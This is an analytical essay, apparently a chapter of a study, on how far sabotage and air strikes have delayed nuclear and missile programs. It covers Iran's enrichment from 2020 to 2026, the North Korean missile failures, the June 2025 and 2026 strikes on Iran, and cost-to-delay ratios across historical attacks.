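| May 2020 | | 1,572 | 0 | 0 |
| November 2020 | Assembly hall | 2,443 | 0 | 174 |
| February 2021 | Fakhrizadeh | 2,968 | 0 | 870 (by March 31) |
| May 2021 | Power failure | 3,241 | 2.4 | 1,402 |
| August 2021 | Karaj | 2,441 | 10.0 | 1,402 |
| November 2021 | | 2,490 | 17.7 | 1,581 |
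| May 2024 | | 6,201 | 142 | nearly 7,400 (all plants) |

Iran's total stock of enriched uranium grew by about 5 kilograms a day from May 2020 to February 2021, even though Iran lost the assembly hall and Fakhrizadeh was killed during that period. It grew by only 2.9 kilograms a day in the quarter of the power failure. The IAEA explained that the stock fell the following summer because Iran was turning uranium enriched to 2 percent into a smaller amount enriched to 5 percent, so sabotage did not cause that fall.

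The centrifuge column, by contrast, can understate the effect of sabotage. The count rose quickly after Iran lost the assembly hall, but most of the new machines were IR-2ms, and Iran did not have to build them because it had put about 1,000 into storage under the 2015 deal. The IR-4s and IR-6s are a better sign of what it could still assemble. Iran planned six IR-4 cascades for the main plant, had two by April 2021, and still had two in November. That pause is the clearest sign of sabotage in the record, although the losses at the assembly hall and at Karaj both contributed and their effects cannot be separated in the data. By May 2024 the pause had ended, and Iran had nearly 7,400 advanced centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024).

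### What the nuclear deal did

Diplomacy changed these numbers far more than sabotage did. The 2015 deal limited Iran to 203 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67 percent, and to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for enrichment. Its breakout time rose to at least a year. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, but Iran kept its stock within the limit until July 2019. It then broke one limit after another. By the time President Biden took office in January 2021, breakout time was two or three months, according to USIP.

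Breakout time therefore fell by nine or ten months after the American withdrawal. The April 2021 attack, the largest of the second wave, raised it by about half a month. Iran's stock of enriched uranium began growing a year before the July 2020 explosion, so a reader of a chart that starts in 2020 could wrongly conclude that sabotage caused the expansion. Iran started expanding because the deal was collapsing, though the attacks probably affected how fast and how far it went, above all in the move to 60 percent enrichment.

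Monitoring the deal cost only 9.2 million euros a year, by the IAEA's estimate. The main concession to Iran was sanctions relief, and critics said Iran would spend the money on armed groups abroad. Several of the deal's limits were also due to expire over the following decade.

Sabotage could also reduce the chance of a new agreement. Suppose a restored deal would have lengthened breakout time by nine months, and the April attack made such a deal 10 percentage points less likely. The expected loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 months, more than the half month gained. Nobody knows how much the attack changed the probability of a deal, and a restored deal might have added less than nine months because Iran had learned to run better machines. Anyone who thought the deal itself was dangerous, as Israel's government did, would have seen wrecking the talks as a benefit.

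### Claims of missile sabotage

In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad of The New York Times reported that three years earlier President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missiles. After the order, many of the missiles exploded or veered off course. Supporters of the effort believed it had delayed North Korea's ability to threaten American cities with nuclear weapons by several years.

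The main evidence of sabotage was the test record of the Musudan, a missile meant to reach the American base on Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016, and seven of the tests failed. Sanger and Broad themselves reported that they could not tell how many of the failures sabotage had caused, and that some experts blamed bad manufacturing.

Two years later they described a similar American program against Iran. It had begun under George W. Bush and slipped faulty parts and materials into Iran's supply chain for rockets. They noted that 67 percent of Iran's attempts to reach orbit had failed over 11 years, compared with 5 percent of similar launches worldwide. In August 2019 another Iranian rocket blew up on its launch pad. Trump published a photograph of the damage and said the United States had not been involved.

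Jeffrey Lewis, a missile analyst at the Middlebury Institute in California, argued in Foreign Policy in April 2017 that there was little evidence of sabotage in North Korea. The failures were concentrated in missiles that the country had just begun to fly, and its established types mostly worked. Ordinary engineering trouble would produce the same pattern. The worldwide failure rate of 5 percent is also a poor standard for Iran, because most launches elsewhere use rockets that engineers have spent years correcting. The American Vanguard rocket failed in 8 of its 11 attempts to orbit a satellite between 1957 and 1959, and the V-2 had similar early trouble.

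### What seven failures in eight can show

How much the Musudan's record proves depends on how often it would have failed anyway. If each test fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least seven failures in eight is

8*p*⁷(1 − *p*) + *p*⁸

If working sabotage would make 90 percent of tests fail, it would have an 81 percent chance of producing a record this bad. On that assumption, the last column gives the updated probability, by Bayes' rule, for an analyst who gave sabotage a 1 in 4 chance of working before seeing any tests.

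| Ordinary failure rate | Chance of 7 or more failures in 8 without sabotage | Probability of working sabotage after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 percent | 89 percent |
| 70 percent | 26 percent | 51 percent |
| 80 percent | 50 percent | 35 percent |

Vanguard had a failure rate of 73 percent. If new missiles normally fail about that often, seven failures in eight tests raise the probability of sabotage only from 25 percent to around 50 percent. An analyst who expected new missiles to work half the time would be nearly convinced of sabotage by the same tests.

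The evidence is weaker still because tests of one design are not independent. A single bad valve or weld can ruin every flight until engineers find it, so long runs of failures are more common than the formula implies. Commentators also picked out the Musudan because it had failed so often, which weakens the evidence further. If North Korea had been testing five new types, each with an ordinary failure rate of 50 percent, the chance that at least one would do this badly would be 16 percent, compared with 4 percent for a single type.

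Test results alone cannot establish whether American sabotage caused North Korea's missile failures. Settling the question would require wreckage containing a planted fault, an account from North Korean engineers, or American records matching particular attacks to particular failures, none of which is public.

### North Korea's successes in 2017

North Korea gave up on the Musudan and turned to missiles with a different engine. The first of these, the Hwasong-12, flew successfully in May 2017 after three probable failures that April. On July 4, four months after the report of a delay of several years, North Korea successfully tested its first intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-14. A second Hwasong-14 test later that month also succeeded, as did a November test of the larger Hwasong-15, which could probably reach any part of the United States.

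North Korea's later successful tests do not prove that sabotage had failed, since they might have come even sooner without it. But they limit how much delay the Musudan failures can have caused. The first failed test was in April 2016, and the replacement missile flew 13 months later. Even if sabotage caused every failure in between, it kept North Korea from having a working missile of that range for about a year. If it also pushed the engineers towards a better engine, it may have helped North Korea build an intercontinental missile sooner.

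## The strikes on Iran's nuclear program, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear program they had earlier sabotaged in secret, and in February 2026 they attacked Iran again. Both campaigns were open war rather than sabotage, but they show how long far greater force could delay the same program. By American intelligence estimates, the 2025 strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and the first two months of the 2026 war added nothing more.

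### The twelve days of June 2025

Israel attacked on June 13, 2025. Its aircraft destroyed a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, cut off power to the main underground plant and dropped ground-penetrating bombs on its halls. On June 22 American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each, two on Natanz and 12 on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. An American submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump announced a ceasefire the next day.

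Albright and Faragasso surveyed the damage from satellite images in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*. Natanz had held more than 18,400 centrifuges underground and about 700 in the pilot plant. Their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security, later estimated that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were knocked out at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is about seven times the highest estimate for the sabotage of April 2021. Inspectors have not entered the halls since the strikes, so the figure probably includes all the machines installed there, whether or not anyone has confirmed they were broken.

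The attacks at Isfahan wrecked the plant that turned natural uranium into gas for the centrifuges, and a production line that turned enriched uranium into metal. The core of a bomb is metal, so Iran would have to build another line in secret before it could make a bomb. Israel also bombed a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, several workshops for centrifuge parts, and the offices of the military organization that had taken over Iran's weapons research. Israel killed more nuclear scientists in 12 days than had died in the whole covert campaign. Its ambassador to France told the Associated Press that at least 14 were dead.

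### The American estimate before and after

Before the June 2025 war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. After the war, they estimated it would take nine months to a year. Both estimates come from a May 2026 Reuters report, which Ynet also published as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

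Iran Watch's summary of Slattery, Landay and Banco's *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (2026) gives a different starting point, putting the earlier estimate at nine months and the later one at a year. But the full text puts the earlier estimate at three to six months, citing two people who knew the assessments, and The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) gives the same numbers. Iran Watch seems to have mistaken the two ends of the later range, nine months to a year, for the earlier and later estimates.

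By the summary's figures, the strikes would have added only three months. In the full report, the range rose by six months at both ends, from 3–6 months to 9–12 months, so the strikes could have added as little as three months (from six to nine) or as much as nine (from three to twelve). These figures are increases in the time to a bomb, not program delays.

### The war of 2026

The second war began on February 28, 2026. Trump said he wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but he and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, also hoped to bring down its government. Ben-Yishai (2026) writes in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* that they moved hastily, partly because Israeli intelligence had found a chance to kill the supreme leader and his security chiefs within minutes. Gordon (2026) writes in *Epic Fury's Epic Cost* that American forces had struck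 more than 13,000 targets by the truce of April 7.

In early May the American agencies still estimated that Iran would need up to a year to build a bomb. According to Ynet, the estimate had not changed because American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and the arms industry, and because few large nuclear targets remained that aircraft could destroy easily and safely. Israel had hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the program, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material "as far as we know", and that it was probably too deep for American bombs to reach.

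The war may have reduced the nuclear danger even though the estimate did not change. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that Iran's loss of air defenses would make its nuclear sites harder to defend. Weaker defenses would not make a bomb take longer to build, but they would give the United States and Israel a better chance of interrupting the work.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but American strikes had resumed by July. Intelligence analysts then described the two countries as stuck between peace and war, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). The May estimate does not cover these later strikes.

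### Six months or several years

Other estimates are much higher. Ben-Yishai, an Israeli military analyst, estimated a delay of three to five years after speaking to unnamed experts in intelligence, military operations and nuclear science. Albright and Faragasso gave no number, but judged that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" Iran's enrichment program and that the program would take a long time to recover.

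Later images support them. In November 2025, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso found in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* that Iran did not seem able to enrich much uranium or make many centrifuges. It had not repaired the pilot plant or the power supply at Natanz, and it had scattered 19 of the plant's cooling units around the site, which it could hardly have done if the plant were running. The entrances to Fordow were still full of the soil Iranian crews had put there before the American attack. To restore its earlier capacity, Iran would need to replace the conversion plant at Isfahan and import a lot of equipment despite sanctions.

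The estimates range from six months to five years mostly because they measure different things. An industry with some 20,000 centrifuges could plausibly be out of operation for three to five years. The American agencies estimated how soon Iran could make one bomb with whatever it had left. A single bomb takes far fewer machines, so both estimates could be right.

"Set back by years" can also mean that a program has returned to where it stood years earlier. In April 2022 the State Department thought Iran needed about a year to finish a weapon, close to the agencies' estimate after the strikes. In that sense the attacks may have undone about three years of progress, although different officials made the two estimates and may have used different assumptions. Iran would not necessarily need three years to make up the loss.

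### Why the uranium matters more than the ruined halls

When Israel attacked, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, with almost 99 percent of the work of bringing it to weapons grade already done. Suppose Iran could set up one hidden cascade like the IR-6 cascade that ran in the Natanz pilot plant in 2021, which had fewer than 200 machines and produced about 870 separative work units a year. The time it would need to make 25 kilograms at 90 percent, enough for one bomb, depends on the starting material:

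| Starting material | Work needed (separative work units) | Time for one cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at 60 percent | 70 | 1 month |
| Uranium at 3.5 percent | 1,350 | 19 months |
| Natural uranium | 4,800 | 5.5 years |

With the 60 percent uranium, Iran could therefore make the material for a bomb with less than 1 percent as many centrifuges as it lost. The same cascade could bring the whole stock to weapons grade in under a year:

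- work for the whole stock = 440.9 ÷ 40 × 70 ≈ 770 units
- time = 770 ÷ 870 × 12 ≈ 10.6 months

The IAEA counts the stock as enough for ten bombs.

The attackers needed to eliminate both Iran's centrifuge halls and its enriched uranium, but they eliminated only the halls. The halls would have mattered more if Iran had lost the enriched uranium and kept the centrifuges. Even if all 22,000 centrifuges had been old IR-1s, they could have enriched enough natural uranium for a bomb in about three months.

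This also helps explain why such heavy damage added only about six months. If enrichment takes a month, the finishing date depends on the work on the weapon, so the added time comes mainly from the lost metal line, the dead scientists and the wrecked laboratories. If Iran lost all its uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, a single cascade would need 19 months, and enrichment would take longer than the work on the weapon.

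### Where the uranium is

The best public breakdown of Iran's enriched uranium by site comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, as cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The institute places 265 to 287 kilograms at Isfahan, up to 80 kilograms at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. The IAEA thinks about half of the total was in the tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 it confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent there, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026).

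Most of the enriched uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran would not need heavy equipment to move it. US intelligence reportedly believes that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance. American officials considered sending troops into the tunnels to seize the uranium.

The vehicle movements seen in overhead images are ambiguous. Before the American attack, a line of trucks stood outside Fordow. The trucks may have been taking uranium away, but Albright and Faragasso suggest that Iran might have been bringing valuable items into a plant it thought no bomb could reach. At Isfahan, Iran has since rebuilt one tunnel entrance and added two thick barriers that would stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic there, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog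 says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. In November 2025 the agency still believed that the uranium had not left the three sites, although Iran could have moved it within them.

### Estimates without inspectors

Inspectors normally check such material every month, but by early December 2026 they had not seen it for almost 18 months. The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for June 13, 2025, and the agency reported in September 2026 that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Ynet's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) describes a confidential report from June 2026 in which the agency told governments that it could not carry out its duties in Iran.

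One bomb needs about 40 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or 9 percent of Iran's stock. Inspectors would therefore have to find more than 90 percent of the stock before they could rule out that Iran had diverted enough for a weapon. Satellite images can show a new barrier or a truck, but not how much uranium is in a cylinder.

Iran's supply of centrifuges is just as uncertain, because it had built some before the war without installing them, and nobody outside the country knows how many. If Iran has a few hundred of them in a secret hall, it could be a month from weapons-grade uranium. If the strikes crushed the cylinders or Iran has no working cascade, it could be much further away. Estimates of the outage are also uncertain, because they rest on images of known sites.

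The killing of scientists may have lengthened the delay, by an amount nobody can measure from photographs. David Albright told Reuters that bombing cannot wipe out knowledge, but that a country can lose practical know-how.

By the American estimate, Iran could have built a bomb by the summer of 2026 if it had begun a secret rush right after the June 2025 war. There is no public sign that it has built one. Iran may not have tried, or the work may take longer than the agencies thought, and without inspections outsiders cannot tell which.

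### Deeper sites and the position in December 2026

Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz, is the site that worries Western analysts most. Iran has been building tunnels there to replace the centrifuge assembly hall it lost in 2020, and Albright and colleagues think they could also hold an enrichment plant. Aircraft did not attack the site in June 2025, and by that November the tunnels looked nearly complete. Iran had also made it harder to reach the entrances to an older tunnel complex next to them, where it may have moved uranium from Natanz during the war.

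The digging at Pickaxe Mountain began years before the 2025 strikes, so it is mainly a reaction to the earlier sabotage. The strikes made the site more valuable to Iran because it is now an obvious place to rebuild what the bombs destroyed. In September 2026 a new report on the site caused alarm, and Trump had repeatedly threatened to attack the mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). The article also suggests that the war may have strengthened Iran's case for a bomb.

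Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. In November 2026 the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" and did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

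That month, Iran raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 percent, Stephen reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that it let inspectors back in (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). Israel wanted another joint attack, but it was unclear whether Trump would agree, according to CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* (2026).

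On December 4 the United States and Israel still disagreed about the timing of an attack. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment*, the White House reportedly expected sanctions to weaken Iran without an immediate attack, while Israeli leaders wanted to consider attacking before Iran rebuilt its missiles and air defenses.

### What the June 2025 strikes cost

Bilmes (2025), in *Costs of United States Military Activities in the Wider Middle East*, estimates that the June 2025 operations cost the United States $2.04 billion to $2.26 billion. Most of that, $1.8 billion to $1.95 billion, paid for about 150 interceptors that American forces fired to protect Israel from Iranian missiles. Excluding the interceptors and the cost of protecting and evacuating American bases, the strike itself comes to about $180 million to $240 million for bombers, bombs, cruise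 missiles and supporting aircraft. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, estimated $100 million to $132.5 million for the munitions it could identify, which is consistent with that total.

Israel spent more than the United States. Its 12-day campaign cost its military and economy 22 billion shekels ($5.8 billion) by an early estimate and 25 billion ($6.6 billion) by a later one, according to Ynet's *War cost against Iran and Hezbollah set to reach 65 billion shekels*. About 10 billion shekels of this was civilian cost, by the estimate in the Bank of Israel's *Research Department Staff Forecast, July 2025* (2025). Together the two countries spent or lost about $7.8 billion to $8.9 billion.

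The next table divides these costs by the months the strikes added to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. The central estimate is six months, with a range of three to nine.

| Costs included | Total | Per month, if 3 months | Per month, if 6 months | Per month, if 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American strike only | $180–240 million | $60–80 million | $30–40 million | $20–27 million |
| All American costs | $2.04–2.26 billion | $680–750 million | $340–380 million | $230–250 million |
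| American and Israeli costs | $7.8–8.9 billion | $2.6–3.0 billion | $1.3–1.5 billion | $0.9–1.0 billion |

The top row makes the strike look too cheap because the six months resulted from both countries' bombing. The American bombers arrived after nine days of Israeli attacks. The bottom row overstates the cost of the nuclear part because Israel was also attacking missiles, air defenses and commanders. The cost of the interceptors should still be counted, since Iran fired its missiles in response to the attack. The nuclear share probably cost at least several hundred million dollars a month.

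Using Ben-Yishai's figure of three to five years lowers the combined cost to between $130 million and $250 million a month. But that figure is for how long the outage would last, and Iran could build a bomb before it ended.

### What the 2026 war cost

The published totals for the second war cover different periods and leave out different things:

| Estimate | American cost | Fighting covered | Main limits |
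|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, April 29 | $25 billion | February 28 to late April | Leaves out damage to bases |
| Officials quoted by CBS News | Nearly $50 billion | February 28 to about the end of April | No published breakdown |
| Pentagon, May 12 | $29 billion | February 28 to mid-May | Leaves out damage to bases |
| CSIS | About $40 billion ($34–42 billion) | First deployments to the June memorandum | Leaves out costs already in the budget |

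The Pentagon's first figure was mostly for munitions. Two weeks later, the Pentagon added $4 billion for repairs, replacements and keeping forces in the region. CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion* attributes much of the gap to equipment the United States had used up or lost, such as 24 Reaper drones that can cost $30 million or more each. The estimate in CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* includes $26.1 billion for munitions and $4 billion to $9.4 billion for damage to bases. It is the most useful of the four because CSIS shows how it calculated the total.

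None of these figures includes the American strikes from July onward. Fortune's *How much did the Iran war cost* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was still referring reporters to its $29 billion figure in late June. It also cites a Moody's Analytics estimate that the war cost American taxpayers and consumers at least $132 billion. Israel's finance ministry put the country's direct defense costs at 22 billion shekels (about $7.2 billion), but Calcalist's *$11 billion and counting* argues that the real total was far higher.

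Charging all of this cost to nuclear delay would give a meaningless result, since in May American agencies saw no added delay. Most of the 13,000 American targets had nothing to do with the nuclear program. The money also went to attacks on Iran's missiles and military industry, to defending bases and, after the truce, to a naval blockade. But Trump gave the nuclear program as a main reason for the war, so some of the cost belongs to it. Even 1 percent of the CSIS estimate would be $400 million, more than the American strike of June 2025 cost.

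### What Iran has spent

Estimates of Iran's spending are even less precise. *Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (2013), a study by the Carnegie Endowment and another research group, put the program's cost at well over $100 billion, most of it lost foreign investment and oil revenue. The Arab Strategy Forum in Dubai later estimated more than $500 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Nuclear Program has Cost over $500 Bn*. DW reports estimates of $2 trillion to $3 trillion for losses from sanctions alone.

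The only large construction cost in these accounts is for the Bushehr power reactor, which was not among the enrichment and weapons sites that the attackers set out to destroy in June 2025. The reactor cost $8 billion to $11 billion according to DW, and over $11 billion according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report Analyzing Iran's Nuclear Program Costs and Risks*.

The Carnegie Endowment study argued that neither economic pressure nor force could end the program, because Iran had put too much money and pride into it. If so, Iran's large past losses make it less likely to stop, and destroying more of what it has built may not change that.

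The delay ratio uses yearly spending on the nuclear program itself. The only available estimate is Malone's from 2012, a crude range of $224 million to $826 million a year that is probably too low for 2025. If the six added months count as a delay, the ratio is between 0.4 and 2.2 for the American strike alone, and between about 20 and 80 for everything the two countries spent and lost that June.

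## What destroying cost compared with building

The wide range of delay ratios for the June 2025 strikes is not unusual for attacks of this kind, and many attacks have no cost figures.

The table compares 17 attacks and campaigns, marked S for covert sabotage or killing and A for air strikes. Sums of money are not adjusted for inflation, and an empty cell means no usable figure exists. The last column uses the scale introduced for the Cold War cases.

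| What was hit | Outage | Program delay, low | Program delay, high | Attack cost | Rebuilding cost | Program spending per month | Replacement ratio | Delay ratio | Evidence of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water supply, Norway, 1942–44 (S, A) | 5 months, then permanent | 0 (bomb) | 10 months or more (reactor) | Under $40 million | $2.8 million | $28,000 | | Above 1 | Strong for the reactor |
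| V-2 center, Peenemünde, 1943 (A) | 7 weeks | 1 month | 6 months | 50 million marks | | 21–53 million marks | Probably above 1 | 0.2–2.4 | Strong |
| V-1 ramps, France, 1943–44 (A) | | 0 | 4 months | 600 fighters, plus bombs and fuel | | 470 fighters | | 0.4 to about 1 | Partial |
| German engineers in Egypt, 1962–63 (S) | | | | | | | | | Weak |
| Faulty parts for Soviet buyers, 1980s (S) | | | | | | | | | Weak |
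| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 (A) | Permanent | Below 0 | 15 years | $10–100 million | $200 million | $6 million | 0.05–0.5 | 0.01–0.1, or no value | Partial |
| Koeberg power station, 1982 (S) | Up to 18 months | 12 months | 18 months | 0.1 million rand | 50–500 million rand | | 0.0002–0.002 | Far below 1 | Strong |
| Designer of Iraq's long-range gun, 1990 (S) | | | | | | | | | Partial |
| Reactor, Syria, 2007 (A) | Permanent | 0 | Permanent | $23 million | | | Probably below 1 | | Partial |
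| Natanz centrifuges, Stuxnet, 2007–10 (S) | About a year | Below 0 | 2 years | $250 million–2 billion | $20 million | $19–69 million | 12.5–100 | 1.2–36 | Partial |
| Iranian scientists, 2010–20 (S) | | | | | | | | | Weak |
| North Korean missiles, 2014–17 (S) | | Below 0 | 1 year | | | | | | Weak |
| Natanz assembly hall, 2020 (S) | 9 months or more | 0 | 3 months | | | | | | Partial |
| Natanz power supply, 2021 (S) | Up to 4.5 months | Below 0 | 0 | | Up to $50 million | | | | Partial |
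| Karaj workshop, 2021 (S) | 2 months | | | | | | | | Weak |
| Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 (A) | 3–5 years | 3 months | 9 months | $180–240 million, or $7.8–8.9 billion | | $19–69 million | | 0.4 to about 2, or 20–80 | Partial |
| Iran, from February 2026 (A) | | 0 | 0 | About $40 billion | | | | No value | Partial |

For Iran in 2025 and 2026, the delay columns show the months added to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and the 2026 entry covers only the first two months of fighting. The heavy-water cost is an upper limit, calculated as if every bomber in the November 1943 raid had been lost. The rebuilding cost for Osirak and the attack costs for Koeberg and Syria are assumptions explained earlier. The delay ratios for Stuxnet and the V-1 ramps are based on an assumed three-month delay.

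### Neither ratio has a typical value

The replacement ratio ranges from 0.0002 at Koeberg to 100 for Stuxnet. At Koeberg, small mines damaged a huge plant that had taken years to build. Stuxnet's developers put great effort into breaking machines that cost about $20,000 each and that Iran could make by the thousand. Both were covert sabotage, so the method of attack does not explain the difference.

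The delay ratio depends heavily on how much the target was spending. At the higher rate in the table, the V-2 program spent about $21 million a month, roughly 750 times as much as the German uranium project.

The attack on Koeberg is the only one with both ratios clearly below 1. It cost about 8,000 rand for each month of a one-year delay, at a site with nearly 5,000 workers to pay. Koeberg was a civil power station, however. Among attacks on weapons programs, the Osirak raid comes closest, with a low replacement ratio and, if it delayed Iraq at all, a low delay ratio.

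### How much depends on what one counts

Adding indirect costs can change the result completely:

| Cost added | Attack and ratio | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and realistic testing | Stuxnet, replacement | 0.2 | 12.5 or more |
| Protection against reprisals | Osirak, replacement | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| The rest of the fighting | June 2025, delay | 0.4 to about 2 | 20–80 |

The ratio of 0.2 for Stuxnet uses Malone's $4.7 million estimate, which left out espionage. Adding the cost of intelligence work is enough to make Stuxnet more expensive than building what it destroyed. Reprisals raised the cost of destroying Osirak tenfold, but didn't change whether it was cheaper than building the reactor.

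Failed attempts matter less when sabotage costs far less than repairing the damage. The ANC could have failed at Koeberg hundreds of times, at the same cost each time, before its spending matched even the low estimate for repairs, a margin the heavy-water campaign did not have.

Neither ratio accounts for loss of life. The Peenemünde estimate includes the monetary value of trained bomber crews as military assets but omits the 500 to 600 foreign laborers killed in the bombing.

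If a strike starts a wider war, the cost of that war can exceed all the other costs. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) describes American planning for a strike on North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994. A 1995 estimate was that a general war there could cost up to $100 billion and kill 100,000 Americans. A North Korean defector thought a limited strike had an 80 percent chance of starting one. On those figures, the expected cost of war was up to $80 billion, or 8,000 times the direct cost of the Osirak raid. Reiter also notes that Congress appropriated $207.5 billion for the Iraq War from 2003 to 2005, although Iraq no longer had a program to destroy.

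### The statistical studies

The main statistical work on such attacks is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. It covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were opposed. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

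That average may not explain an individual case. Fuhrmann writes in his survey of the history that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India gave up a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation.

After their 2010 study of when states attack, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 in a second study to see whether attacking works. They found that peacetime attacks had modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks did worse, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

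The finding about peacetime attacks rests on few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two such attacks since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. If destroying Osirak sped up Iraq's program, as the later evidence suggests, only the Syrian raid still supports the finding. Reiter, who counts Saddam's response to the Osirak raid against it, concludes that limited strikes are generally ineffective.

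Fuhrmann and Kreps also predicted in 2012 that bombing Iran would achieve little, because it had many sites, possibly some secret ones, needed foreign suppliers less than Iraq or Syria, and had enough skilled people to rebuild quickly. The six-month delay added by the 2025 attack broadly fits that prediction. But the attackers reached the main known enrichment plants, and five months later Iran showed little sign of rebuilding them.

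### Programs that fail without an attack

Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that bad management has slowed nuclear programs more than any outside attack. All seven states that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's project was unfinished.

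Hymans, a political scientist, rejects the usual explanations for the slowdown. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began, and air strikes have a mixed record. Leaders do lose interest in projects, but he thinks they do so because the projects are already failing. In his view, the main cause is that states with weak civil services ran most later projects, and their rulers drove scientists with threats and rewards instead of letting them organize their own work.

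Iraq is his main example. In the mid-1980s Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the program, set impossible deadlines and made teams compete. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the work on centrifuges, how long the first one would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first test. China, by contrast, gave its program's manager, Nie Rongzhen, a free hand and tested a bomb after about five years, according to a review published by the Carnegie Endowment.

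Critics doubt that management explains so much. *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), by McAllister, Chase and colleagues, reviews Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the book-length version of the argument. In it, Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union had the kind of government Hymans blames and still ran the second most efficient bomb project in history. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, notes that Saddam mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Iraq's shortage of skilled people and its weak industry, and asks why the same government succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

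The averages survive these objections even if the explanation does not, and they matter for the counterfactual. An attack cannot delay a program that was never going to succeed. Chase lists the six failures as Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria. Leaving out Iraq and Syria, which Israel bombed, four of the seven finished projects failed, or 57 percent. An attack that would set a successful program back by two years is then worth about ten months on average:

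expected delay = 24 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 10 months

Seven projects are too few to give a reliable failure rate, and outside pressure helped stop some of them. Counting on a program to fail is also risky for a rival. Hymans described North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, as a fizzle and said its second had not worked properly either. Eight years after the second test, the country had a missile that could probably reach any part of the United States.

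### Why delay varied

The amount destroyed is a poor guide to the length of the delay. The June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and caused a delay of about six months, while two mines among the cables at Koeberg caused a delay of about a year.

Koeberg's cables and the German reactor's heavy water were both bottlenecks, and the attack on each caused a delay of ten months or more. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq and Syria also had one main facility each when Israel attacked. But a bottleneck on one route to a bomb may not hold up the whole program. Iraq got around its loss by switching from plutonium to enriched uranium, and Germany could have used graphite instead of heavy water.

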